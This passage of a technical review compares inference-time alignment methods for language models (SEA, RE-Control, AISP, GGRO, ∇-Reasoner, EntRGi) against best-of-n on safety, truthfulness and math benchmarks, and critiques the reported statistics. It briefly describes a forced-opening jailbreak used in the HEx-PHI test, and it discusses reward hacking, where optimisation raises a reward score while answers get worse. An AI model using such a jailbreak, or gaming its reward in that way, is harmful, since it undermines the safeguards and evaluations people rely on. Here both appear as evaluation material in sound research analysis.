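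Du and colleagues address this by using the gradient only to propose a change from one real token to another, then comparing actual energies to accept or reject it. QAlign applies the same kind of test to its rewritten endings. Du and colleagues also penalize proposals by distance. They explain that the sampler would otherwise reject almost every proposal, because the gradient predicts the effect of a small movement and most tokens are far apart. SEA's gradient has the same weakness when used to compare distant tokens.

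Correct sampling also improved the text. Du and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 to generate restaurant reviews about a given type of food. Their best sampler succeeded 99% of the time, with a perplexity of 5.2 (lower is more fluent), close to the 5.1 that GPT-2 scored without steering. MuCoLa succeeded less than 60% of the time, with a perplexity of 33.

Du and colleagues did not test SEA, which came later, but it also lacks an acceptance test. Yuan and colleagues write that SEA's logits converge to the reward-tilted distribution as the number of steps grows. Their implementation departs from the conditions for convergence in several ways. It replaces the plain gradient step with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size. It stops after a few dozen steps, which they acknowledge is usually too few to converge. The noise, as printed in the paper, has a variance of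 1 at every step size $\eta$, while Langevin dynamics requires $2\eta$, or 0.2 at $\eta$ = 0.1.

The noise seems to matter little. Removing it raised the harmful rate on AdvBench from 5.58% to 6.73%, or six more requests out of 520. SEA is therefore best understood as an optimiser that improves a draft, and the theory of the reward-tilted distribution doesn't guarantee that its output stays close to the base policy.

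### Harmful requests

The strongest results are on AdvBench. Yuan and colleagues used three "base" models that had instruction tuning but no preference training, and the safety-trained 1B Instruct model mentioned earlier. Each cell below gives the share of responses that a separate classifier labeled harmful, followed by the average reward.

| Method | 1B base | 3B base | 8B base | 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
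| One response | 65.96% (−12.42) | 50.77% (−11.95) | 14.42% (−8.10) | 0.77% (−2.36) |
| Best-of-64 | 43.85% (−7.16) | 28.27% (−6.13) | 8.85% (−4.29) | 0.77% (−1.55) |
| Chunk-level beam search | 24.81% (−8.24) | 23.65% (−7.62) | 6.35% (−3.84) | 0.96% (−2.11) |
| SEA | 5.58% (−5.61) | 6.92% (−4.03) | 3.85% (−1.83) | 0.19% (−0.38) |

With the 1B base model, SEA has a harmful rate of 5.58%, compared with 24.81% for chunk-level beam search, the next-best method. Yuan and colleagues' abstract reports this as a relative improvement of 77.51%. SEA's advantage over best-of-64 is 38 percentage points with the 1B model, 21 with the 3B model and 5 with the 8B model, so SEA helps most when the base model is least likely to produce a safe response.

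For the 3B base model, reward scores had a standard deviation of about 2.5. SEA raises the average score by 7.92 points, or about 3.2 standard deviations. Under the normal model from earlier, best-of-n would need roughly 800 draws to match that gain, assuming the model is still accurate that far above the mean.

But the rewards don't support the claim that SEA is free of the base policy's limits. If it were, all the models should get similar scores, but as the base model grows, SEA's average reward rises from −5.61 to −4.03 to −1.83, and its reward lead over best-of-64 grows from 1.55 points to 2.10 and 2.46. A single response from the safety-trained 1B model also has a higher reward and a much lower harmful rate than SEA achieves with the 1B base model.

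SEA's advantage over best-of-n doesn't depend on having the best reward model. When Yuan and colleagues replaced theirs with one that ranks lower on a standard safety benchmark, SEA's harmful rate with the 1B base model rose to 10.58%, still far below the rate for best-of-64 with the original reward model.

### Truthfulness and mathematics

On 100 questions from TruthfulQA, the pattern is different.

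| Truthful answers | 1B base | 3B base | 8B base | 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 59% | 64% | 62% | 72% |
| Best-of-64 | 78% | 74% | 72% | 77% |
| SEA | 78% | 80% | 76% | 89% |

With the 1B base model, SEA ties with best-of-64. Its largest lead over best-of-64 is with the Instruct model, where rejection sampling comes closer to SEA than best-of-64 does, at 86%. Each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so most of the differences between SEA and best-of-64 could be chance. With the 3B base model, SEA's average reward is lower than best-of-64's, at −2.93 compared with −2.73.

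Yuan and colleagues also tested SEA on the mathematics problems they had used for best-of-n, again with the 1B Instruct model. On GSM8K, SEA answered 58.0% correctly with an average reward of 7.28, and best-of-64 answered 57.0% correctly with an average reward of 1.78. Increasing best-of-n from 8 to 64 draws had raised the average reward by 3.0 points and the number of problems solved by 29. SEA raised the reward by another 5.5 points but solved only two more problems, so most of the extra reward doesn't reflect correct answers.

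On MATH, SEA reached 32.0% accuracy, compared with 27.5% for a single response, which is the strongest baseline because best-of-n lowered accuracy. The gain is nine problems out of 200, and the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The headline relative improvement of 16.36% could therefore be chance. Still, SEA raised the same reward model's score to 10.83, compared with 7.41 for best-of-64, without losing accuracy.

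A test on Llama-2-13B-Chat shows a clearer benefit. SEA scored 55% on GSM8K, best-of-64 scored 46% and a single response scored 32%.

### Time and memory

A gradient step takes more computation than generating a token, because it requires a forward and a backward pass through both models. However, each step processes all positions in parallel, while ordinary generation produces tokens one after another. Yuan and colleagues measured the overhead on AdvBench with the 8B base model, a 3B reward model and two A100 graphics cards.

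| Method | Seconds per response | Memory per card | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 7.32 | 27.7 GB | 8.85% |
| Best-of-128 | 11.32 | 35.2 GB | 7.11% |
| ARGS | 63.29 | 62.8 GB | 8.27% |
| SEA, 1 chain, 10 steps | 4.71 | 34.2 GB | 6.73% |
| SEA, 4 chains, 10 steps | 5.82 | 48.1 GB | 4.04% |
| SEA, 4 chains, 50 steps | 9.22 | 48.1 GB | 3.85% |

With four chains and 10 steps, SEA is 20% faster than best-of-64 and less than half as likely to return a harmful response, but it uses 74% more memory. With 50 steps, it is 26% slower than best-of-64. The times vary between requests, with standard deviations of about half the average.

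Increasing the optimisation steps from 10 to 50 prevents only one more harmful response out of 520, although Yuan and colleagues report that rewards on AdvBench take 30 to 60 steps to settle. Most of the safety gain therefore occurs before the rewards settle, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the gradient.

### How much comes from the reward gradient

Yuan and colleagues removed parts of SEA one at a time, using the 1B base model. The table gives harmful rates on AdvBench.

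| Version | Four chains | One chain |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.58% | 13.65% |
| Random starting logits | 4.04% | 11.73% |
| No reward term | 19.62% | 31.15% |
| No base-policy term | 12.69% | 25.38% |
| No noise | 6.73% | 17.31% |

Removing the reward gradient more than doubles the harmful rate, but a single chain without it still reduces the rate from 65.96% for an ordinary response to 31.15%, about two thirds of the full single-chain improvement. With four chains, the version without the reward term reaches 19.62%, which is better than best-of-64 and chunk-level beam search. The description leaves out how SEA chooses among the four results. If the reward model makes that choice, it still helps the four-chain version without the reward term, though it can't help the single-chain version.

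Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain without reward guidance to the random noise in Langevin dynamics, which explores more responses. This is doubtful because removing the noise had little effect, although they only removed it with the reward term in place. The base-policy term alone is also unlikely to explain the gain, because it favours text to which the base model assigns high probability, and most of this model's responses are harmful.

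The restriction to the top k tokens and the final rewrite could each account for some of the gain, and Yuan and colleagues report no ablation of either. In the rewrite, the base policy generates a new response with the draft in its prompt, much like the revision methods in the previous section. Yuan and colleagues describe no such step for best-of-n. Rewriting the output of best-of-64, or a single ordinary response, would show how much the rewrite contributes.

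SEA without the reward term has an average reward of −7.26 with four chains, almost the same as best-of-64's −7.16, but its harmful rate is less than half that of best-of-64. Something other than the reward must make its responses safer, or at least make the classifier rate them as safer. Chunk-level beam search has a similarly low harmful rate for its reward without rewriting anything, so the rewrite isn't the only possible cause.

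On TruthfulQA, the single-chain ablations provide no evidence that the reward gradient helps. The full method gave truthful answers to 69% of questions, compared with 72% without the reward term and 76% without the base-policy term. With only 100 questions, these differences could be due to chance. With four chains, the full method reached 78%, compared with 70% without the reward term.

### Remaining ties to the base policy

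On AdvBench, SEA did slightly better starting from random logits than from a base-policy draft. Yuan and colleagues explain that the original draft is often harmful and hard to improve. On TruthfulQA, however, starting from random logits lowered the four-chain result from 78% to 70% and the average reward from −3.64 to −5.11. When the draft is reasonable, starting from it gives SEA an advantage that a few dozen gradient steps from random logits don't make up for.

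The update also favours tokens that are already likely, because in the formula $p_v(r_v-\bar r)$ the push on a token's logit is proportional to its current probability. If "408" started at one in a million, a plain gradient step would hardly move its logit. Adam counteracts this by enlarging gradients that are consistently small, but it usually moves a logit by no more than about $\eta$ per step. On the mathematics benchmarks, $\eta$ is 0.01 and the reward on MATH settles after about 80 steps. In that time, the gradient can move each logit by about 0.8 and the gap between two tokens by about 1.6, which changes their relative odds by a factor of about five. On AdvBench, where $\eta$ is 0.1, 50 steps can change the odds by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. These are rough limits, since the noise moves the logits too.

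The decoding rule limits SEA more firmly, to the 10 tokens that the base policy ranks highest at each position on AdvBench and TruthfulQA, and to the top 1,000 on the mathematics benchmarks. On the first two, if a good response needs the eleventh-ranked token, best-of-n with ordinary sampling might draw it, but SEA can't produce it before the final rewrite.

This rule still allows whole responses that the base policy would almost never write. If SEA chose a token with a probability of 1% at each of 50 positions, the response would have a probability of $10^{-100}$ under the base policy. Best-of-64 could make it at most 64 times as likely. So SEA removes the limit on sampling complete responses, much as selection between partial responses does, and replaces it with a limit on each token.

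That extra reach should come with a large KL divergence from the base policy, but Yuan and colleagues report only 3.91 nats for SEA, about the same as for best-of-128. The best-of-n figures in the same comparison exactly match the upper-bound formula given earlier. SEA has no such formula, and they don't explain how they calculated its KL divergence.

Another measurement in the paper suggests that the two figures aren't comparable. For one harmful request, the paper plots the divergence between the original and optimised token distributions at each position. After optimisation, it is around 5 nats at most positions and close to 8 towards the end of the response. Over roughly 50 positions, this adds up to about 250 nats. This sum isn't the divergence between the distributions of complete responses, but 3.91 looks much more like an average per token than a total.

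Yuan and colleagues use the figure to argue that SEA is no more prone to reward hacking than best-of-n. Their better evidence is SEA's win rates of 90% to 93% under three language-model judges that did not guide the search, compared with 71% to 76% for best-of-256. These results suggest that SEA's higher rewards reflected better responses in that test, but they don't show that SEA stays close to the base policy, because there is no comparable divergence figure.

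### An independent comparison

Hankun Lin and Ruqi Zhang tested SEA on other benchmarks in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, published in June 2026. They proposed a rival method that also uses the reward gradient, but only to choose occasional guiding tokens, so they had a reason to find faults in SEA. Their comparison of SEA with best-of-64 is more neutral because both were baselines.

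They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For the 3B model, they used the same reward model that Yuan and colleagues had used in their main experiments.

| Test | 8B, one response | 8B, best-of-64 | 8B, SEA | 3B, one response | 3B, best-of-64 | 3B, SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, unsafe answers (lower is better) | 54.0% | 34.3% | 42.2% | 67.8% | 65.9% | 64.1% |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused (lower is better) | 6.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
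| HH-RLHF, helpfulness from 1 to 10 | 8.03 | 8.67 | 7.34 | 7.66 | 8.11 | 6.89 |
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 84.0% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, accuracy | 44.1% | 52.5% | 49.9% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 30.7% |

With the 8B model, best-of-64 beats SEA on all five tests. SEA still beats a single response from the plain model on four of them, but scores lower on helpfulness. A language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gave the helpfulness scores for 150 prompts. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests, with 100 and 210 questions here, and the results are averages over four runs.

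With the 3B model, SEA does worse than a single response on helpfulness and both question-answering tests. On MMLU-Pro it loses 8.8 points, while best-of-64 gains 4.7. It beats best-of-64 only on harmful requests, by 1.8 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs. These results are a more direct test of the claim that SEA is least affected by a weak base model, and they count against it, because SEA's advantage should then grow as the model gets smaller.

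Lin and Zhang explain that changing logits directly often produces incoherent text, which the base model then has to repair. The quality of the final response therefore still depends on what the base model can write. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the text is still flawed after the repair. Asked what the physics laboratory CERN did in 2012, SEA describes the Higgs boson as a particle "predicted but the Standard Model", while best-of-64 answers in clean sentences.

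The comparison may understate what SEA can do. Lin and Zhang say they chose the settings for every baseline by grid search, but they describe SEA as starting from one complete response and don't mention parallel chains. In Yuan and colleagues' ablation, a single chain did much worse than four. Fewer chains could explain some of the shortfall against best-of-64, but they probably don't explain why SEA does worse than leaving the response unchanged.

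The safety results are harder to reconcile. Yuan and colleagues argue that SEA is especially robust because it changes every position, while other methods mainly affect the first few tokens. In their adversarial test of 50 harmful requests, SEA with the 1B Instruct model never gave an unsafe answer. Lin and Zhang's HEx-PHI test is also adversarial, but SEA gave unsafe answers to 42.2% of requests with the 8B model and 64.1% with the 3B model. The two tests used different requests, models and safety classifiers, so we can't tell what caused the difference, but the earlier result doesn't generalise to every adversarial test.

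The type of task may explain why SEA did so well on AdvBench but poorly on question answering. A model can refuse a harmful request in many ways, and even a clumsy refusal counts as safe. But the steps of a solution to a reasoning problem have to be consistent with each other, so changing one number requires matching changes elsewhere. A per-token gradient helps little with such coordinated changes, and a weak base policy has little ability to repair the result.

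## Other ways to steer a response in continuous space

SEA adjusts the logits at every position of a finished draft. Other continuous-space methods change the model's hidden states, or use the reward gradient to pick a few tokens and leave the rest to the base policy.

### Adding a vector to the hidden states

Before a language model picks a token, its last layer converts a vector $z_t$, the output of the layer before it, into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. RE-Control, which Kong, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, adds a control vector $u_t$ to this output:

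$$y_t\sim\mathrm{softmax}\big(W(z_t+u_t)+b\big)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the weights of the last layer. For Llama-3-8B, $z_t$ has 4,096 entries, while the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Changing $z_t$ therefore can't set each logit separately, and the logits of tokens with similar rows in $W$ rise or fall together.

RE-Control chooses $u_t$ by gradient ascent on a *value function*, a network that predicts the finished response's reward from the hidden state. This network first needs training on hidden states paired with the rewards of the responses they led to. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kong and colleagues collected such examples from 349,000 prompts in SHP, a dataset of human preferences. Storing every hidden state of one 128-token response per prompt would take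 about 370 gigabytes for a model the size of Llama-3-8B. As with the value estimates described earlier, a weak base policy provides few good examples to learn from.

Kanai and colleagues ran RE-Control with Llama-3-8B on SHP prompts. Its responses averaged −9.28 on a reward model called UltraRM, compared with −2.38 for best-of-1,024. The comparison favors best-of-n, which generated 1,024 candidates while RE-Control wrote one response, and it relies only on reward-model scores. In a related test on 100 prompts, RE-Control moved only 0.17 nats from the base policy, so it had hardly steered the model.

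### Steering without gradients

The method that Kanai and colleagues propose adds vectors in the same place but needs no value function and no gradient. They call it adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits, or AISP, where "pre-logits" is their name for $z_t$. It finds useful vectors by trial and error:

1. Set a mean vector $u_t=0$ for every position in the response.
2. Draw n noise trajectories. Each trajectory $i$ has one vector $v_t^i$ per position, drawn from a Gaussian with mean $u_t$ and variance $\sigma^2$.
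3. Generate a response from each trajectory by adding $v_t^i$ to $z_t$ and always taking the most likely token.
4. Score the responses and replace each mean by a weighted average of the noise:

$$u_t\leftarrow\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar w_i\,v_t^i,\qquad \bar w_i\;\propto\;\exp\left(\frac{r_i}{\lambda}-\frac{1-\alpha}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t^{\top}v_t^i\right)$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $\kappa$ rounds and return the highest-scoring of all $n\kappa$ responses.

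In the first round the old means are zero, so the weights depend only on the rewards. With $\lambda$ = 0.3, responses that score 1.9, 1.4, 0.3 and −1.2 get weights of 84%, 16%, 0.4% and practically zero. The second round then explores around a blend that is mostly the noise that produced the best response.

AISP derives its update from a reward-tilted distribution over noise instead of text. This target distribution is proportional to $p(V)\,e^{r/\lambda}$, where $p(V)$ is the density of zero-mean noise for a whole response. AISP approximates the target with a Gaussian of fixed variance. The means that minimize the divergence of the target from this Gaussian also minimize the expected squared distance to noise drawn from the target. They are therefore the target's average noise vectors, which the weighted average estimates.

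The second term in the weight corrects for drawing noise around the current means rather than zero, which pulls the means back towards the base policy. Kanai and colleagues found that a strong pull kept rewards low, so they chose values of $\alpha$ between 0.999 and 0.99999, which leave at most a thousandth of the pull.

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring response, so a single round of AISP becomes best-of-n, except that the variety comes from noise in the hidden states instead of ordinary sampling. As implemented, this holds at any $\lambda$, because AISP returns the best response it has generated and the weights affect only later rounds. A user limited to 8 draws therefore has little to gain, since splitting them into rounds leaves very few scores to learn from.

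Even without guidance, the noise is a reasonable source of candidates. Best-of-1,024 with unguided noise scored higher than ordinary best-of-1,024 in seven of the 12 combinations of model, reward model and dataset.

### Rewards and quality under AISP

In the main experiments, AISP generated 32 responses in each of 32 rounds. The table shows average UltraRM scores on SHP prompts for this setup and for a shorter run of 16 rounds.

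| Base policy | Best-of-512 | AISP, 512 samples | Best-of-1,024 | AISP, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −3.81 | −3.46 | −2.38 | −1.39 |
| Vicuna-7B | −2.58 | −2.55 | −1.78 | −1.46 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −4.92 | −4.41 | −3.43 | −2.39 |

The two halves of the table are probably not comparable. Best-of-n with Llama-3-8B gains 1.4 points from doubling the number of samples, but under the normal model a doubling at this size adds only about 0.2 standard deviations. Within each half, AISP's lead depends on having many samples. It beat best-of-n in seven of the 12 combinations with 512 samples and in all 12 with 1,024.

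When Kanai and colleagues plotted reward against samples, AISP started below best-of-n and overtook it later. One likely reason is that each round must estimate about half a million numbers (128 vectors of 4,096) from 32 scores. Each vector is also tied to a position, regardless of the text there. If a change of opening turns "Sure" into "Sorry", AISP still applies the vector for position 20, although its weight came from a response with different text. Smaller rounds can help. In a test with 128 samples per prompt, AISP could beat best-of-128 as long as each round had at least four samples.

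The rounds have to run one after another. On an A100 graphics card, a round of 32 responses took 7.75 seconds, so 32 rounds take about four minutes. Best-of-n takes almost the same time per 32 responses but can generate responses on several cards at once.

Kanai and colleagues report a gain in reward of about 40% at most, but the percentage means little because adding a constant to every score would change it without changing any ranking. Their evidence on quality is more modest. GPT-4 compared AISP's responses with those of best-of-1,024 in three trials of 100 prompts each. On average, AISP led by 1 to 14 points in the six SHP combinations, and ranged from 1 point behind to 7 ahead on HH-RLHF. The lead in a single trial has a standard error of up to about 10 points, so the small leads mean little, but most of the differences favor AISP.

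AISP also beat best-of-n on tasks with checkable answers. With Llama-3-8B and 1,024 samples, it solved 41.4% of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, compared with 34.1% for best-of-n. That is a lead of 12 problems, which fell to 8 when responses could be longer. On GSM8K, AISP solved 67.5% and best-of-n 66.0%. AISP probably improved the true quality of responses, but by less than we would expect from the rewards.

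AISP also moves much further from the base policy than best-of-n sampling does. With $\lambda$ = 0.3 and $\alpha$ = 0.9999, its estimated KL divergence was 90.6 nats, while best-of-1,024 can't exceed 5.9. Much of that divergence was unnecessary, since raising $\lambda$ to 1 cut it to 19.3 nats with almost no change in reward.

### Letting the gradient choose a token

The method in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, GGRO for short, works like Nudging, but the reward gradient takes the place of the small aligned model. To decide where to intervene, it measures the entropy of the next-token distribution,

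$$H=-\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v),$$

which is high when many tokens are plausible. The usual threshold of 1.5 nats corresponds to a choice among about 4.5 equally likely tokens. GGRO then builds the response one segment at a time:

1. The base policy writes a segment, always taking its most likely token, until the entropy passes the threshold.
2. The reward model scores the segment, and a backward pass gives the gradient of the score with respect to the segment's first token.
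3. GGRO puts the token that the gradient favours most at the start, and the base policy writes the rest of the segment again.
4. After up to 8 versions, GGRO keeps the highest-scoring one and moves on to the next segment.

The printed formula for step 3 has the wrong sign and would favour tokens that lower the reward, but the surrounding text makes the intended sign clear. The rule does not limit the choice to tokens that are likely under the base policy, so GGRO can insert a token that ARGS or SEA would have excluded from its candidates.

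Lin and Zhang compared GGRO with best-of-64 on the same tests on which they ran SEA.

| Test | 8B, best-of-64 | 8B, GGRO | 3B, best-of-64 | 3B, GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, unsafe answers (lower is better) | 34.3% | 26.2% | 65.9% | 59.4% |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused (lower is better) | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness from 1 to 10 | 8.67 | 8.75 | 8.11 | 8.11 |
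| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 92.8% | 94.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, accuracy | 52.5% | 54.0% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

None of these measures is the reward that guided the search, so the gain on harmful requests is a real improvement, though it comes with a few more refusals of harmless ones. The other differences are small. When Gemini-2.5-Pro compared the 8B model's helpfulness responses in pairs, GGRO won 45.3% of the time against best-of-64 and lost 44.7%.

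The HEx-PHI test suits GGRO. An attacker forces every response to begin "Sure, I can help with that", which makes a refusal unlikely from the first word. This leaves best-of-n with few safe candidates to choose from, but an unexpected token can undo the effect of the forced opening. With Qwen3-8B, which resists this attack better, GGRO gave unsafe answers to 11 of 100 requests and best-of-64 to 14.

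The leads over best-of-64 on HEx-PHI and the two question-answering tests are smaller for the 3B model than for the 8B model, whereas a remedy for weak base policies should help the weaker model more. However, the 3B model also had a weaker reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### A test of coverage that measures reward

Lin and Zhang argue that GGRO gives the model better coverage of good responses. They tested this on 50 MMLU-Pro prompts by comparing GGRO's candidate segments with segments the base policy wrote without gradient guidance. GGRO's segments had higher rewards, both on average and for the best segment at each step.

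This shows that following a score's gradient raises that score. Counting the candidates that led to a correct answer would test coverage more directly. The ablations give better evidence. Without the gradient, GGRO becomes a search over segments sampled from the base policy.

| Version, 8B model | HEx-PHI, unsafe | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 26.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% |
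| No gradient | 38.0% | 93.0% | 52.9% |
| Token sampled from the gradient's distribution | 29.7% | 89.0% | 53.3% |

On harmful requests, the gradient prevents about a third of the unsafe answers. On the question-answering tests, it makes a difference of about two questions out of 100 and two out of 210, which could be due to chance.

Lin and Zhang report that sampling the token (last row) often inserts incoherent ones, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge falls below that of the search without gradients. Yet sampling still gives far fewer unsafe answers than that search. Part of the safety gain may therefore come from interrupting the forced opening with almost any odd token. Inserting random tokens would test this.

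GGRO seems less prone to reward hacking than best-of-n. On MMLU-Pro's validation questions, its accuracy rose steadily as the number of versions per segment went from 1 to 8. Best-of-n's accuracy peaked and then fell as n rose to 48, while its reward kept rising. Best-of-64 was therefore past its peak accuracy, so a smaller n might have removed some of GGRO's 1.5-point lead on that benchmark.

The next table gives the total time for 100 responses with the 8B model.

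| Method | HH-RLHF | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 201 min | 1,092 min | 1,293 min |
| CARDS | 92 min | 286 min | 528 min |
| GGRO | 252 min | 274 min | 367 min |

GGRO is slower than best-of-64 on short answers but takes about a quarter of the time on long ones. Part of the time saved comes from using a higher entropy threshold of 2.0 on the question-answering tests, so GGRO intervenes less often. On HEx-PHI, the same threshold raised the rate of unsafe answers to 38%, the same as without gradients. GGRO's peak memory on HEx-PHI was 32 GB, compared with 44 GB for best-of-64 in batches of 16.

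### Gradient descent before each token

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, optimise a whole draft, much as SEA does, but keep only its first token. From the text so far, ∇-Reasoner does the following:

1. The base policy writes a complete continuation $y$, and the method stores its logits.
2. Gradient descent adjusts all the logits to lower the same energy that SEA uses.
3. The method samples the next token from the adjusted logits at the first position and discards the rest of the optimised text.
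4. If this token differs from the original one, the base policy writes a new continuation after it. The method keeps the new token only if the new response scores higher than the old one.
5. The procedure moves on to the next token.

As in COLD, the end of the draft can influence its beginning, but in ∇-Reasoner the base policy still generates every word of the continuation. To avoid running an optimisation for every token, ∇-Reasoner skips positions with low entropy or small gradients, reuses continuations from one token to the next, and recomputes the most compute-intensive part of the gradient only when a top token changes. After 8 continuations, it stops optimising and finishes the response normally.

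The table gives accuracy for best-of-8 followed by ∇-Reasoner.

| Base policy | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.2 / 71.0 | 50.1 / 51.5 | 22.5 / 23.3 | 13.3 / 15.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.8 / 80.4 | 55.9 / 56.8 | 22.5 / 26.6 | 18.3 / 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.2 / 55.8 | 26.1 / 28.9 | – | – |

All ten comparisons favour ∇-Reasoner, and accuracy doesn't depend on the reward model, so the gain over best-of-8 is probably real, but it is small. The largest difference on MATH-500, 3.6 points, is only slightly above its standard error of about 3 points if the two runs are treated as independent. The improvement of more than 20% that Wang and colleagues report is relative to a single greedy response. For Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH-500, best-of-8 already provides 26.4 points of the 27.2-point improvement. A majority vote over 8 samples did better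 than ∇-Reasoner on AIME25 with both Qwen models, at 20.0% and 22.5%, although Wang and colleagues write that their method outperforms every test-time baseline.

∇-Reasoner reportedly makes up to 40.2% fewer model calls than the sampling baselines. Generating one token counts as one call, and so does a parallel pass over a whole sequence, which processes a thousand times as many tokens for a 1,000-token draft. The two kinds of call can take similar time when a graphics card handles a single response and spends most of its time loading weights. However, best-of-8 can generate its eight responses together and load the weights once for all of them. Fewer calls therefore don't show that ∇-Reasoner is faster or uses less computation.

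It is more informative to test how often the proposed tokens improve the response. Wang and colleagues found that 29% to 40% of the new tokens failed to produce a higher-scoring response with optimisation, compared with 66% to 67% of draws without it. The baseline figure matches chance, since the $k$-th of 8 equally good draws is the best so far with probability $1/k$, which means that on average 66% of the draws bring no improvement. Part of the difference may arise because ∇-Reasoner keeps the beginning of a response that has already scored well, while each baseline draw starts afresh. A fairer control would try a different token at the same position without using the gradient.

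### Reward gradients at inputs that are not text

All the gradient methods use a reward model to score changes that no real text can make. The problem is especially visible in diffusion language models, because most positions are still undecided early in generation. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) compares the ways of handling it.

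At each step, a masked diffusion model predicts a distribution $q$ over tokens for every hidden position. Reward guidance takes a few gradient steps on the logits of these distributions before the model reveals some of the positions. The reward model's input at each hidden position can be the *soft vector*, which is the average of all token embeddings weighted by $q$. The gradient is then exact, but the vector may lie far from any real token's embedding, where the reward model was not trained. The input can instead be the embedding of a token sampled from $q$. The reward model was trained on such embeddings, but the gradient is only approximate, as with SEA's straight-through estimator.

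The new method, EntRGi, mixes the two:

$$e=(1-w)\,e_{\text{soft}}+w\,e_{\text{token}},\qquad w=\frac{H(q)}{\log K},$$

where $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. It relies on soft vectors when the model is confident and on real tokens when it isn't.

The experiments used Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model. Each method generated four responses per prompt and kept the best. The table gives the guiding reward and the rating from a separate judge model, LMUnit, for RewardBench 2 prompts at two sampling temperatures.

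| Method | Reward, T = 0.1 | Judge, T = 0.1 | Reward, T = 0.7 | Judge, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.18 | 3.74 | 2.99 | 4.15 |
| Soft vectors | 2.19 | 4.12 | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Real tokens | 2.95 | 4.19 | 3.62 | 4.22 |
| EntRGi | 3.07 | 4.22 | 3.91 | 4.25 |

EntRGi's gradients seem to help a lot at T = 0.1, but at that temperature best-of-4 chooses among nearly identical candidates, and its best response scores only 0.13 above its average one. At T = 0.7 that gap grows to 1.61, and EntRGi's lead in the judge's scores shrinks from 0.48 to 0.10. On the two other sets of prompts, the lead is 0.07 and 0.02. The gradients did raise true quality a little, but much of the advantage at T = 0.1 came from the lack of variety in best-of-4's candidates.

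The comparison also gives best-of-4 far less computation. Best-of-4 scores each response once, while the guided methods make three passes through the reward model at every generation step. A 100-step response would need 300 passes, each with a gradient computation.

Inputs that match no token are less harmful than one might expect. Soft vectors beat real tokens on reward at T = 0.7 and lost to them at T = 0.1, so neither the error from soft vectors nor the error from real tokens is always worse. EntRGi's success doesn't show which error matters more, because its inputs stay mostly soft. With two equally likely tokens, $H(q)$ is 0.69, and Tejaswi and colleagues put $\log K$ at about 11. The real token therefore gets a weight of only 6%, and the reward model receives a vector close to the midpoint between two words. Even with 55 equally likely tokens, the real token's weight is only 36%.

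Taking too many gradient steps is more clearly harmful. Tejaswi and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps per generation step and found that three or four worked best overall. Beyond four, the judge's ratings fell sharply. On RewardBench 2, the guiding reward kept improving up to about five steps, so just past four steps the method was raising the reward while making the responses worse.

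### Getting back to fluent text

A change that looks good in vector space must also produce good text when decoded. Kanai and colleagues measured how repetitive each method's responses were by multiplying the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences, so a score near 1 means little repetition. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna-7B and the Eurus reward model, best-of-1,024 scored 0.87 and RE-Control scored 0.07. With Gemma-3-4B, RE-Control scored practically zero, meaning it repeated the same phrases over and over. AISP scored 0.87 with Vicuna-7B and 0.80 with Gemma-3-4B. It generates each response from left to right, so the model can adapt to whatever the noise changed earlier. In the early rounds, the noise changed only about 10% of the tokens.

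GGRO and ∇-Reasoner avoid incoherent text by having the base policy generate nearly all of it. This works well when an otherwise capable model is one or two unlikely tokens away from a good response, as in the forced-opening attack, but it can't supply a long derivation that the model can't continue on its own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method's performance still seems to be limited by the base and reward models, particularly when little computation is available.

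### Access to weights and vocabularies

Best-of-n needs only text from one model and scores from another, while every method here needs more.

| Method | From the language model | From the reward model | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Text | Scores | Not needed |
| RE-Control | Hidden states that the user can change | Scores, to train the value function | Not needed |
| AISP | Hidden states that the user can change | Scores | Not needed |
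| GGRO | Next-token probabilities, continuations of a given text | Gradients | Shared in every test |
| ∇-Reasoner | Logits and gradients | Gradients | Required |
| EntRGi | Logits that the user can change | Gradients | Partial overlap is enough |

Of these methods, only best-of-n works through an interface that returns nothing but text. GGRO comes closest among the others because it never takes a gradient through the language model. It would need only the reward model's weights if the interface also reported token probabilities and let the user supply the start of a response.

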